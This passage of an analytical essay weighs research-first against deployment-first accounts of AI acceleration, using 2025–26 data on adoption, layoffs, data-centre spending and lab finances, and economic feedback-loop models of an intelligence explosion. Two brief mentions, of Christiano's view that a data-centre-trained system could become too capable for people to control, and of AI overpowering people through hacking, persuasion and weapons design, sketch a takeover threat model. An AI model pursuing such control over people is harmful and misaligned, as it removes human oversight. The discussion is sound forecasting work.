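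Patel and Han give good reasons to interpret the numbers cautiously. Small models benefit more from carefully selected text than large ones, which have room for lower-quality text as well. Better designs also made it possible to train much larger models, a benefit that a comparison of small models misses. Although Patel later listed artificial text among the main improvements, the study didn't test whether such text can expand a collection without making models worse.

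The tests matter even more for this question. A model can answer multiple-choice questions about accounting without being able to run an accounts department, much as Claude knew about the cave in *Pokémon Red*. The study shows that machine learning researchers greatly improved what models learn from text, but not that the text contains what a payroll clerk knows. The growing market for experts who write tasks suggests that some of that knowledge is missing. Patel is an investor in Mechanize, so he presumably sees value in both kinds of data.

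### Learning after release

People also learn most jobs by doing them. A newly qualified accountant doesn't know the firm's clients or which of its spreadsheets are unreliable, but finds out within a few months. An AI system that learned this way could start work with large gaps in its knowledge.

An AI system can learn from its work in several ways. It can keep notes and read them before each task, which leaves the underlying model unchanged. The developer can also retrain a copy of the model on one customer's work. The most powerful method would combine what many copies had learned in different workplaces into one model that could work in all of them. Ten thousand copies working around the clock would accumulate 10,000 years of experience in a year, which is as much as Barnett and colleagues thought models would need. This experience would help only if the system could identify which of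 its actions had worked and customers allowed it to share the lessons.

Patel says current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. In September 2026, Millidge also said that slow progress might be due to the failure to solve continual learning (learning new things without a separate round of training). If the problem stays unsolved, a model will have to learn nearly everything about a job before release, and the quality of the training data will matter more.

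Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 that weaker AI would transform the economy before powerful AI arrived, has since given the strongest version of the opposing view. In an interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. He also expects superintelligence to be good at learning from real-world experience. On this view, training has to produce an excellent learner, which can then pick up the details of each job once it is deployed.

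This is a convincing reply to the claim that broad ability is *impossible* without deployment data. It is less informative about whether today's training methods will produce such a learner, which is the main uncertainty. A system could also overpower people without being able to do every job, since skill at hacking, persuasion and designing weapons might be enough.

### When deployment data would be necessary

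Deployment data would be necessary for broadly capable AI only if three things were true: experts could not put enough of their knowledge into simulations, practice in the simulations they could build carried over poorly to real jobs, and released models were slow to learn what was missing. If any of these were false, deployment data would save money or time, but a laboratory could build such AI without it.

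In software, experts can clearly build good simulations, and the skills learned in them carry over well. For jobs that depend on other people's reactions, the first two conditions are more plausible, and the third depends on progress in continual learning. A fairly direct test would be to withhold all records of some profession from a model, put it to work there, and see whether it takes weeks or years to reach the standard of a trained employee.

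Even if all three conditions held, a laboratory might not need *broad* deployment. It could pay a few dozen firms to let its models work alongside their staff, or buy a small company and run it. Broad deployment would be essential only if jobs differed so much between workplaces that a small sample couldn't represent them. It would bring in revenue to pay for computing either way, but that is a separate advantage.

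These limits matter least for AI research. A laboratory's researchers use its models every day, so even without customers it can record their work, ask them to judge the results and build environments from its past projects. Barber and Denain give their researchers' expertise as one reason laboratories build some environments themselves. A lack of deployment data would therefore slow the spread of AI's abilities to other jobs more than it would slow the software feedback loop.

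Patel expects the loop to overcome this too, because more capable AI researchers would find better general learning methods. He notes that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but "can't be my video editor", and predicts that automated research will soon close such gaps. He may well be right if AI systems need a better way to learn, but if they need data on thousands of hours of editors' decisions that nobody recorded, someone will have to collect it first.

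## 2025 and 2026: what deployment has done to output, revenue and jobs

Erdil and Barnett expect several highly disruptive waves of automation before AI brings explosive progress in the economy, medicine or technology. These waves would displace workers on a large scale and change what the public thinks of AI, so there would be plenty of warning in employment statistics. If the research-first view is right, there might be very little, because laboratories could automate most of their own research while employment elsewhere hardly changed.

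By December 2026, many people used AI at work, but it had displaced few of them. Its clearest effect on output had come from the construction of data centres rather than from their use.

### How many businesses and workers use AI

Estimates of how many businesses use AI run from a quarter to almost nine-tenths, largely because the surveys differ in their questions and respondents. The official American figure is the lowest, at 25.0 per cent in the latest results (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). It comes from a survey that asks a representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). Until November 2025 the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services". It now covers any business function, so older figures aren't comparable.

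Surveys of managers give higher numbers. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people, many of them senior executives, conducted in May and June. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* summarises a survey of nearly 6,000 senior managers in four countries. Gallup instead surveys a random panel of American employees and publishes the results in *Artificial Intelligence*.

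| Who answered | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American businesses, autumn 2026 | Any business function, past two weeks | 25% |
| Senior managers in four countries, winter 2025–26 | Any use by the firm | 69% |
| People in organisations worldwide, mid-2026 | Regular use in at least one function | almost 90% |
| American employees, August 2026 | At work, at least a few times a year | 53% |
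| American employees, August 2026 | At work, at least a few times a week | 32% |
| American employees, August 2026 | At work, daily | 16% |

The Census figure counts every firm equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, corrects for this using survey answers from the previous winter, when the 18 per cent of firms that used AI employed 32 per cent of workers.

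Most of this use was shallow. Among firms that used AI, 57 per cent did so in three or fewer business functions, and 66 per cent used it only to help people with tasks, not to take tasks over. Gallup similarly found that in organisations that had adopted AI, 65 per cent of employees thought it had made them more productive, but only 14 per cent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. In the autumn, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reported that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in how much they collaborate or how much mental effort their work takes.

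### Layoffs, hiring and the missing wave

Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs, economists at Goldman Sachs, counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or roughly one worker in 800.

The count could be too low or too high. Lichtenberg notes that it leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, but companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Andy Challenger, whose firm keeps a similar count, has noted that companies also cut jobs to free up money for AI, whether or not AI can do the work. Goldman's own model, which is meant to measure the net effect on employment, put the loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in June. At that rate, the loss over a year would be less than 0.1 per cent of the workforce.

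The monthly numbers don't look like the start of a sustained rise in AI-related job cuts either. By Challenger's count, employers cited AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May 2026, about 40 per cent of all cuts announced that month. In October they cited it for 1,265, the fewest of the year.

Some groups may have fared much worse than the average. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites an August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. But *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026), by economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports that in its baseline model industries' use of AI was associated with a shift towards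 younger and less educated workers. A review by the think tank Brookings judged the evidence on jobs inconclusive, and claims of harm to particular groups premature.

Goldman's economists see a clearer pattern across industries, with weaker job growth in those that use more AI. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in August they described the effects as limited to a narrow set of industries and workers, but in an October memo they said the effects had spread from technology to finance, telecoms and administrative services. The correlation could have other causes. For example, technology companies hired heavily in the years before ChatGPT and might have slowed their hiring anyway.

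Stable employment figures in a growing economy are also weak evidence about future job losses. Briggs's study of earlier automation, described in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew and fell sharply in recessions. In 25 occupations that technology had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 per cent over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. Briggs expects AI to eventually displace up to 9 per cent of workers, or about 15 million people. The layoffs that companies have attributed to AI so far equal about 1.4 per cent of that number.

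If Briggs is right, a wave of layoffs could arrive suddenly, but its timing would depend partly on the business cycle. Employment would therefore be a poor warning sign of how capable AI had become. A mild recession could set off large layoffs without any new model, and employment could hold up through several years of AI progress during a long boom.

The prediction of visible waves therefore remains unresolved. It would fail if technology began to advance explosively before automation had disrupted the labour market, but by December 2026 there had been no explosive advance and no such disruption. Mathematics did speed up dramatically without a wave coming first, which counts somewhat against Erdil and Barnett's prediction, but the new proofs do not yet amount to the medical or technological progress they had in mind.

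They also expected displacement to change public opinion, but so far worry about job losses has outpaced the losses themselves. Briggs wrote that concern about imminent job losses reached a "fever pitch" in the spring and then cooled. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. A year later, about half that share reported a reduction, yet 39 per cent now expect one in the year ahead.

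### Building data centres is not the same as using AI

AI raises GDP in two ways. Companies spend money on buildings and chips, which counts as output immediately. Later, people may use those chips to produce more with the same labour. Only the second effect comes from AI doing work, so only that effect is direct evidence for or against the deployment-first view.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to estimate how much the data-centre build-out has raised output. He reports that by the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP. Imported equipment made up about 1 percentage point of that. GDP measures only domestic production, so a server from Taiwan adds nothing to American GDP when a company installs it in Virginia. The domestic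 remainder is about 0.3 per cent of GDP, which matches the model's estimate of the increase in output.

Shareholders made richer by the stock market boom also spent more. Including this spending raises the estimate to 0.6 per cent of GDP, with unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower than it would have been. These figures exclude any productivity gains, and the build-out's 0.3 per cent does not depend on the computers being used. Furman thinks AI has also started to make workers more productive, but describes the signs as "debatable and not large".

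Goldman estimates that employment in the kinds of construction exposed to data centres is 319,000 above its normal trend, more than the number of layoffs attributed to AI. The net gain in jobs is smaller, because spending on commercial building outside data centres and power has fallen, by 13 per cent over the past year according to Furman. The boom has helped to raise interest rates, and higher rates discourage other projects. The construction jobs are also temporary, since they end when the building work is finished.

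Investment on this scale still matters to the dispute because, as in GATE, spending on computing has surged long before AI does most of the work. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection that the build-out will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or an average of 3.63 per cent of American GDP a year. This spending reflects what investors expect from AI but doesn't show whether those expectations are correct.

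### Productivity inside firms and in the national figures

The gains that people report from using AI mostly do not show up in their firms' accounts. In McKinsey's survey, 80 per cent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 per cent said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit. The latter share was about the same as in 2025, although the share of organisations using AI on a large scale had risen from 38 to 44 per cent.

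Part of the gap may come from using profit as the measure. If every accounting firm halves the time it takes to prepare a tax return, competition will push down the price, and customers will get most of the benefit. Productivity would rise without an increase in profits. Employees may also spend the time they save on something of little value, or misjudge how much time AI saved.

Economists at two regional Federal Reserve banks and several universities surveyed executives at typical American firms and found signs of such misjudgement. Firms' measured gains were smaller than the gains executives perceived (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026, *AI, Productivity, and Work*). The gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. If so, this helps explain why productivity could rise without many layoffs. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found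 AI-related job reductions in only 2 per cent of firms, although firms that used AI in more business functions were more likely to report them.

The evidence for the economy as a whole is thinner and more disputed. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported in February that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson believed productivity growth had doubled in 2025 as AI entered a "harvest phase". Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, had earlier found no trace of AI in the national figures but changed position in March, after a large upward revision to the data. Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), however, concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on overall productivity was still small, and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI had spread. The annual figures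 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics support the sceptical view, since neither output per hour nor TFP grew much faster in 2025 than its long-run average.

Brynjolfsson's "productivity J-curve" describes how measured productivity dips when firms adopt a major technology and rises later. The dip occurs because firms spend time retraining staff and reorganising work. Those hours count as a cost in the statistics, but the new skills and methods don't count as investment. This is a reasonable account of how earlier technologies spread, but it can explain almost any disappointing figure because it includes no estimate of how long the dip should last.

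AI could already be raising output without a clear effect on the national figures. Suppose the 32 per cent of employees who use AI at least a few times a week each save 5 per cent of their working time and use that time productively. That would equal 1.6 per cent more labour, which would raise output by about 1 per cent. Spread over three years, this would add about a third of a percentage point to annual growth, which normal yearly variation could easily hide. Modest national figures therefore rule out a transformation of the economy so far, but they are consistent with useful gains for millions of people.

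### How customers pay for research

AI companies have grown far faster than the economy they sell to. Epoch AI worked out how Anthropic divided its money in 2025, using figures reported that December by The Information, a technology news site.

| Anthropic in 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.5 |
| Computing to serve customers | 2.7 |
| Computing for training and research | 4.1 |
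| Staff and everything else | 2.9 |
| Loss | 5.2 |

About 60 per cent of the computing budget went to research. Each dollar spent on computing for customers brought in $1.67, which left $1.8 billion after the company had paid to serve them. That would have covered 44 per cent of the research computing, with nothing left for salaries. Investors paid for the rest, presumably because they expected many more customers later. Deployment therefore financed research through both customers' fees and investors' expectations of future growth.

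OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. If about $19 billion of that goes to research and development, as the company expected, that work would take a little under two-fifths of the total. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that computing spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

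Most of the research computing is used for experiments. Epoch AI found that the final training run, which produces the model a company releases, took only a small share of research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese laboratories, MiniMax and Z.ai. Customers are therefore helping to pay for computing for experiments, the input that Erdil and Barnett thought would hold automated research back.

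In the short run, customers and researchers also compete for the same chips. A laboratory that has sold more than it expected must take chips from its researchers, turn customers away or find more chips. Anthropic has bought and rented more, including from SpaceX. Laboratories could do this because they used only part of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's share at 10 to 15 per cent, and the combined share of the five best-equipped developers at probably less than half. A successful laboratory can therefore increase its computing faster than world chip production grows by outbidding others, but only until it and its rivals hold most of the supply.

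Demand for AI is easiest to see in coding. In McKinsey's survey, about a fifth of respondents said their organisations were using coding agents on a large scale. Nearly a third said their organisations had decided against buying at least one piece of software because they could build it with such agents. In technology companies the figure was 41 per cent. Gallup found that people who used AI for coding and automation reported the largest productivity gains (Kemp, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*). Coding also dominated the use of Claude in Anthropic's January 2026 study.

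None of this shows what share of AI labs' revenue comes from coding. A short question and a day-long programming job can each count as one use, but the customer pays far more for the second, so coding's share of revenue may well be larger than its share of users. The larger its share of revenue, the more the research-automation and broad-deployment accounts overlap, because demand for coding tools also helps to automate research.

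### Slow adoption or narrow abilities

One explanation for the modest economic effects is that AI can already do much more than firms use it for. Managers take years to reorganise work, and AI research could advance rapidly in the meantime. Gallup's data offer some support for this explanation. About half of American employees say their organisation has adopted AI tools, but only 26 per cent say it has communicated a clear plan for them. Employees whose managers actively support AI are 1.7 times as likely to use it frequently. Laboratories can move much faster, as Anthropic did when it handed research work to Claude during 2026.

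But firms have adopted AI faster than this explanation suggests. Business use is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier. Managers' reluctance also doesn't explain why AI hasn't taken over payroll or bookkeeping, since a new company could use AI for everything from its first day and undercut its rivals. The explanation also treats deployment and research as competitors, although the laboratories' research budgets depend on their sales.

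The other explanation is that AI's abilities are still too narrow. It can draft an email or find a document but can't do a whole job, so it saves minutes and seldom replaces anyone. This fits the low success rate on freelance projects and the fact that most firms use AI only to assist people. It also fits Ho's February 2026 forecast for the tedious job of copying an article to two websites. Ho gave AI a 10 per cent chance of being able to do all of it by the end of the year, and even odds only by mid-2028.

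Supporters of this explanation rely on evidence that quickly goes out of date. McKinsey's respondents answered in May and June, and Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June, but AI scores on freelance projects have risen several-fold within months. Supporters would also be wrong to conclude that narrow abilities can't transform anything, since such abilities have already changed mathematics and software development and could do the same for AI research.

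If slow adoption is the main problem, firms that already use AI heavily should be pulling far ahead, whereas if AI's abilities are too narrow, even those firms should gain only a little. McKinsey's high performers, which attribute at least 5 per cent of operating profit to AI and call its impact significant, are much more likely than others to have redesigned their work around it. That suggests organisation matters, although successful firms may simply have had more money to spend on redesign. If adoption were the only obstacle, the share of high performers should have grown as more organisations used AI on a large scale, but it was still only about 6 per cent of respondents in 2026, the same as the year before.

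## 2026: economic models that combine research and deployment

The 2025 argument about software held the stock of computers fixed, which set aside most of what deployment could contribute. Economists brought the two together in 2026, building on a distinction that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, published in the same month as Erdil and Barnett's essay. They described three ways in which AI can speed up its own development:

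- Software: AI finds better algorithms, so the same chips do more.
- Chip technology: AI designs better chips, so each new chip does more.
- Chip production: AI helps to make more chips.

An explosion could come from improvements in software alone, in software and chip technology, or in software, chip technology and chip production together. Davidson and colleagues call the last of these a "full-stack" explosion.

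The first loop can run inside a laboratory. The second also needs chip makers to adopt the new designs. The third needs deployment throughout the supply chain, as Erdil and Barnett pointed out, because purifying silicon, building factories, generating electricity and driving lorries are ordinary jobs.

The research-first and deployment-first views therefore lie on one scale, from software research to the whole supply chain. People at one end think software is enough, while people at the other think AI progress will accelerate only after machines can build and run the factories. Chip technology is in between, and it matters a great deal in the models.

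### How much research AI would have to automate

In April 2026 Tom Davidson, Tom Houlden and the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek published a general theory of these loops, *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* It treats research fields as a network in which progress in one field can make research in another more productive. For example, better chips run more AI researchers, which can then improve both chips and software. The theory also includes the economic feedback loop.

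Cunningham and colleagues, who build on this work, describe its test for acceleration. For every pair of things that accumulate (algorithms, chips, data and so on), the test calculates how much 1 per cent more of one raises the amount added each year to the other. The results form a table, which a standard calculation reduces to one number, its dominant eigenvalue. If that number is above 1, progress keeps speeding up without outside help.

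A case with two research fields can be worked out by hand. Suppose AI supplies a share f of the research effort in both software and chips, while people's contribution stays fixed. If AI capacity rises by 1 per cent, research effort rises by f per cent. Each field eventually improves by f × r per cent, where r is that field's returns to research. Both improvements add to AI capacity, so the original 1 per cent leads to a further f × (r for software + r for chips) per cent. Progress accelerates if this is more than 1 per cent. The figures below come from older estimates, not from the April paper's calibration.

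Ordinary work enters in the same way. If AI does a share d of ordinary work, and people invest enough to keep it equipped, 1 per cent more AI capacity eventually raises output by d per cent. Spending on chips rises with output, so the full condition is:

f × (r for software + r for chips) + d > 1

The table shows the smallest share of research that AI would have to supply. For chips, it uses an r of 5, which follows from Bloom and colleagues' β of 0.2. For software, it uses two values of r, the 0.83 measured for chess programs and Davidson's 2023 estimate of 1.25.

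| What AI works on | Software r of 0.83 | Software r of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | impossible | 80% |
| Chip research only | 20% | 20% |
| Both | 17% | 16% |
| Both, plus a fifth of ordinary work | 14% | 13% |
| Both, plus half of ordinary work | 9% | 8% |

Chip research dominates because it has had high returns. Once AI contributes to it, the disputed returns to software hardly matter. Research in the rest of the economy adds little, since a β of 3 means an r of only a third.

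Automating ordinary work reduces how much research AI must automate for growth to accelerate, but it isn't enough by itself. If AI did all ordinary work and no research, the total would be exactly 1 and growth would be steady, as in the imaginary country where AI workers at a constant cost kept growth at 5 per cent forever.

The 16 per cent threshold isn't comparable with the 26 per cent of research and development that Anthropic said Claude led in August 2026. Anthropic's figure covers one laboratory's work and excludes chip factories. It is also a share of tasks, whereas f is a share of everything that research needs. If salaries are a third of research costs, a quarter of the staff's work accounts for about 8 or 9 per cent of the total.

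The history of chips is a further reason for doubt. Engineers have used computers to lay out and check circuits for decades, so better chips have helped to design better chips, but progress never accelerated beyond the pace of Moore's Law. Either the computers' contribution was always below 20 per cent, or the simple formula leaves something out.

It leaves out bottlenecks because it assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between what AI and people contribute. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and AI starts with half of the research effort. A tenfold rise in AI capacity then makes the output of AI's tasks so plentiful that further improvement in them matters much less, and the effective f falls from 50 to 9 per cent. Progress would stop accelerating unless AI took over more tasks. The threshold is therefore better read as a condition for starting acceleration than for sustaining it.

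Change can be slow even after the total crosses the threshold. At 1.05, growth would speed up so gradually that people might not notice for years. The chip loops are also slow, because a new design takes years to reach a data centre.

### Multiplying along loops and adding across them

Cunningham and colleagues started from the laboratory instead. They drew AI development as a diagram in which arrows connect inputs to what they help produce, and gave each arrow an elasticity. An elasticity of 0.5 on the arrow from algorithms to capabilities means a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency makes models 0.5 per cent more capable.

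A laboratory's algorithms improve at a rising percentage rate only if the amount of improvement each year grows faster than the level already reached. So the test is whether 1 per cent more efficient algorithms lead to more than 1 per cent more improvement a year. There are two routes by which they could:

1. Past progress makes further progress easier or harder. In Jones's equation this direct effect has a strength of 1 − β.
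2. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models find more improvements. This is what Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop.

An effect that passes through several arrows is the product of their elasticities. Separate routes add up. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is therefore:

(direct effect) + (algorithms to capabilities × capabilities to new improvements) > 1

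In an example where β is 0.6, the direct effect is 0.4. If 1 per cent more efficiency makes models 0.5 per cent more capable, and 1 per cent more capability produces 0.8 per cent more improvements a year, the core loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The total is then 0.8, and the growth rate falls by about 13 per cent with each doubling of efficiency. If models become more useful to researchers, so that 1 per cent more capability produces 1.4 per cent more improvements a year, the core loop rises to 0.7 and the total to 1.1. The growth rate then rises by about 7 per cent with each doubling.

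Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the arrows could also weaken along the way because of shortages of human researchers, compute for experiments, compute to run the AI researchers, data and training compute. They also describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves one part of the system until another part limits further progress. If training consists of two processes that each use half of the computing, and AI makes one of them need almost no computing, overall efficiency only about doubles. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

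### Fifteen per cent needed, nine per cent estimated

To quantify the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measured capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on this index.

On past trends, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index, so one point takes roughly 15 per cent more efficiency. The paper sets the returns to research at 1 because efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. At that value, a laboratory whose algorithms are 15 per cent better needs 15 per cent more research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate. Better AI has to supply that extra effort for progress to continue at that rate by itself, so acceleration sustains itself only if each point on the index raises research productivity by at least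 15 per cent.

To estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which is 16 points higher. At the start of this period, AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded, which is well under the threshold.

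The real figure may be lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4 per cent a point. Research output also rises less than staff productivity, because research needs computing too. With salaries at a third of costs, a fourfold gain in staff productivity would raise research output about 1.6 times, or 3 per cent a point.

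The gain per point could also be higher now, because 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4. The average would still be 9 per cent a point, but the recent gain would be 19 per cent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the gain per point is probably rising, so the calculation is much better evidence about 2025 than about the end of 2026.

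The 15 per cent figure is no more certain, because it depends on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates of that rate range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table varies only this rate and keeps the growth of research effort at threefold.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | First stage of training, small models | 42% |
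| 2.5-fold | First stage of training, frontier models | 18% |
| 3-fold | First stage of training | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages | 7% |

At tenfold a year, the estimated 9 per cent would already be enough. The lower estimates are probably too low for this purpose, because they leave out everything laboratories do after the first stage of training, and that later work now uses much of their computing. But recent research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold, which raises the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

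Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the gain by treating a better model as equivalent to more copies of an older one. Older estimates of that trade-off suggest one point on the index is worth 15 to 30 per cent more copies. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers gives the gain in research output. For a 15 per cent gain, that share would have to be about half if a point is worth 30 per cent more copies, and all of it if a point is worth 15 per cent more. No laboratory publishes this share. OpenAI's share of compute must have been below 1 per cent before it grew 100-fold, and could now be anything from a tiny fraction to most of the total.

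Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's nine economists, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR. They add that the evidence for each possible bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### Each unit of progress costs more

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas came to a similar conclusion in November 2026, in *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, they found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each unit of it had cost more in research spending than the last. They also estimated a model of AI improving itself, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. (Imas is director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind. AGI stands for artificial general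 intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most of what people can.)

One would expect the price to rise for any β above 0, including one low enough to allow an explosion. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, each point makes it about 15 per cent more costly to keep up the pace, and better AI lowers that cost by about 9 per cent. Laboratories have to make up the difference with more staff and chips, so spending per point rises. If AI lowered the cost by 20 per cent, the price would start to fall. Garicano and Imas's result is therefore good evidence that the feedback was still too weak over the period they studied. It can't show whether the feedback will stay too weak, because spending data from years when AI did little research mostly reflect how hard the research was for people.

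The deployment-first view is also compatible with progress that accelerates while becoming more expensive, since someone has to pay for it. In a September essay that Smith summarises, Ramez Naam argued that faster progress would require exponentially more computing and money because of diminishing returns. Customers and investors had been providing both.

### Adding the money

Cunningham and colleagues also extend the condition to include the economic feedback loop, which adds two terms:

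core loop + money for training and data + money for research compute > 1

The middle term doesn't involve better algorithms at all. If revenue rose steeply enough with capability, a company could accelerate just by buying chips.

They have not yet estimated this version, but their figures allow a rough calculation. With a gain of 9 per cent a point, the core loop has a strength of about 0.6. If each point also brings in more money for computing, every 1 per cent increase in that money adds 0.065 through training, because training compute raises capabilities about as much as algorithmic efficiency does. It adds about 0.04 more through research if computing makes up two-thirds of research costs. The total reaches 1 when each point brings in about 4 per cent more money for computing, or about 7.5 per cent with the more cautious gain of 3 per cent a point.

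AI is currently nowhere near raising the whole economy's output by 4 per cent a point. Models have gained about ten points a year, but executives surveyed at more than 5,000 firms expected AI to raise output by only 0.8 per cent over three years. A single AI company could reach 4 per cent a point much more easily. At ten points a year, its budget would have to grow by about half annually, or double to reach 7.5 per cent a point. AI companies' revenue has been roughly tripling every year.

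So within a company, research and deployment together may already be enough for acceleration when neither is enough alone. This result is rough because it attributes to better models revenue that came partly from advertising and from customers slowly getting used to the product. It also assumes that more money buys proportionally more chips, which is true when one company outbids others but not when all of them spend more.

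Unlike a whole economy's loop, a company's is also limited by the size of the economy around it. Tripling OpenAI's 2026 computing budget of about $50 billion every year would take it to $4 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of today's American GDP. Before then, either AI must raise economic output enough to pay for its own growth, or spending must slow, which Halperin calls "running out of GDP". Local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, could slow the loop sooner.

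Money matters even more if better algorithms work only on bigger computers. Research that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithms had improved faster for large models than for small ones. In the extreme case they describe, capability equals training compute multiplied by either efficiency or compute, whichever is smaller. If both start at 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling efficiency alone changes nothing, while doubling both quadruples capability. A software-only explosion would then be impossible, because AI researchers would need more chips for each further gain. But researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they knew that more chips were coming. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for other methods.

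World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* notes that the world's total stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022. While this growth continues, even a core loop that can't sustain itself speeds up progress, because its contribution adds to that of the chips.

### When only narrow capabilities accelerate

Only narrow capabilities, those useful in AI research, feed into the core loop. Broad capabilities determine economic output.

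Broad capabilities can then lag behind. Suppose the loops that run through narrow capabilities have a total strength of 1.2, so that algorithms improve ever faster. Suppose also that each 1 per cent gain in efficiency reduces the effect of further gains on broad capabilities by 0.3 per cent, perhaps because the models lack data on most jobs. Under Cunningham and colleagues' condition, broad capabilities accelerate only if the sum of these two effects exceeds 1, and here it is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. After ten doublings of efficiency, algorithms would be improving at four times their initial rate, and broad capabilities at half theirs.

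They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near future. The effects would be very uneven. Long-standing problems in mathematics would be solved and computational chemistry would produce new materials, while messier work would hardly change. Much of 2026 fits this description, but uneven progress alone doesn't prove that any loop has passed 1.

The line between the two kinds is less clear than in the model. A system optimized only for test scores might still discover a way for models to learn from very few examples, which would help with every job. Patel expects this. But AI researchers could also keep finding improvements that are easy to measure and miss the ones that matter elsewhere.

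AI agents that are each skilled at a broad range of tasks may still not be enough to change the economy. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, argue that transformation depends on thresholds in how well agents coordinate, which tests of a single agent don't measure. For example, a hundred excellent bookkeepers can't replace a firm's accounts department if they lose track of one another's work. If this argument is right, output could respond weakly to better AI for years and then strongly within a short time, so an elasticity measured before the threshold would be a poor guide to the response after it.

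### Which number matters most

The models differ more in what they allow to grow than in their mathematics. In the network theory, chips, software and output all contribute to one another's growth, which makes acceleration easier to reach. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration includes only the core loop, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also holds computing and human labour fixed, but separates two kinds of AI progress that a single index combines. Greater capability lets AI do more of the tasks in AI research, while greater efficiency gets more research out of each chip on the tasks AI already does. Tadepalli shows that a software-driven explosion needs both to improve fast enough, and that neither can make up for the other. The same chips would have to cover more and more work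 if AI took on new tasks without getting more efficient, and if only efficiency improved, the people doing the remaining tasks would limit research.

From recent data, Tadepalli estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough for an explosion and that efficiency is improving at about the minimum rate needed. When Tadepalli varied the inputs at random across their plausible ranges, 49 per cent of simulations produced an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the result. Tadepalli's definition of an explosion is much easier to meet than the one Davidson used in 2025, so the 49 per cent doesn't contradict Davidson's lower odds.

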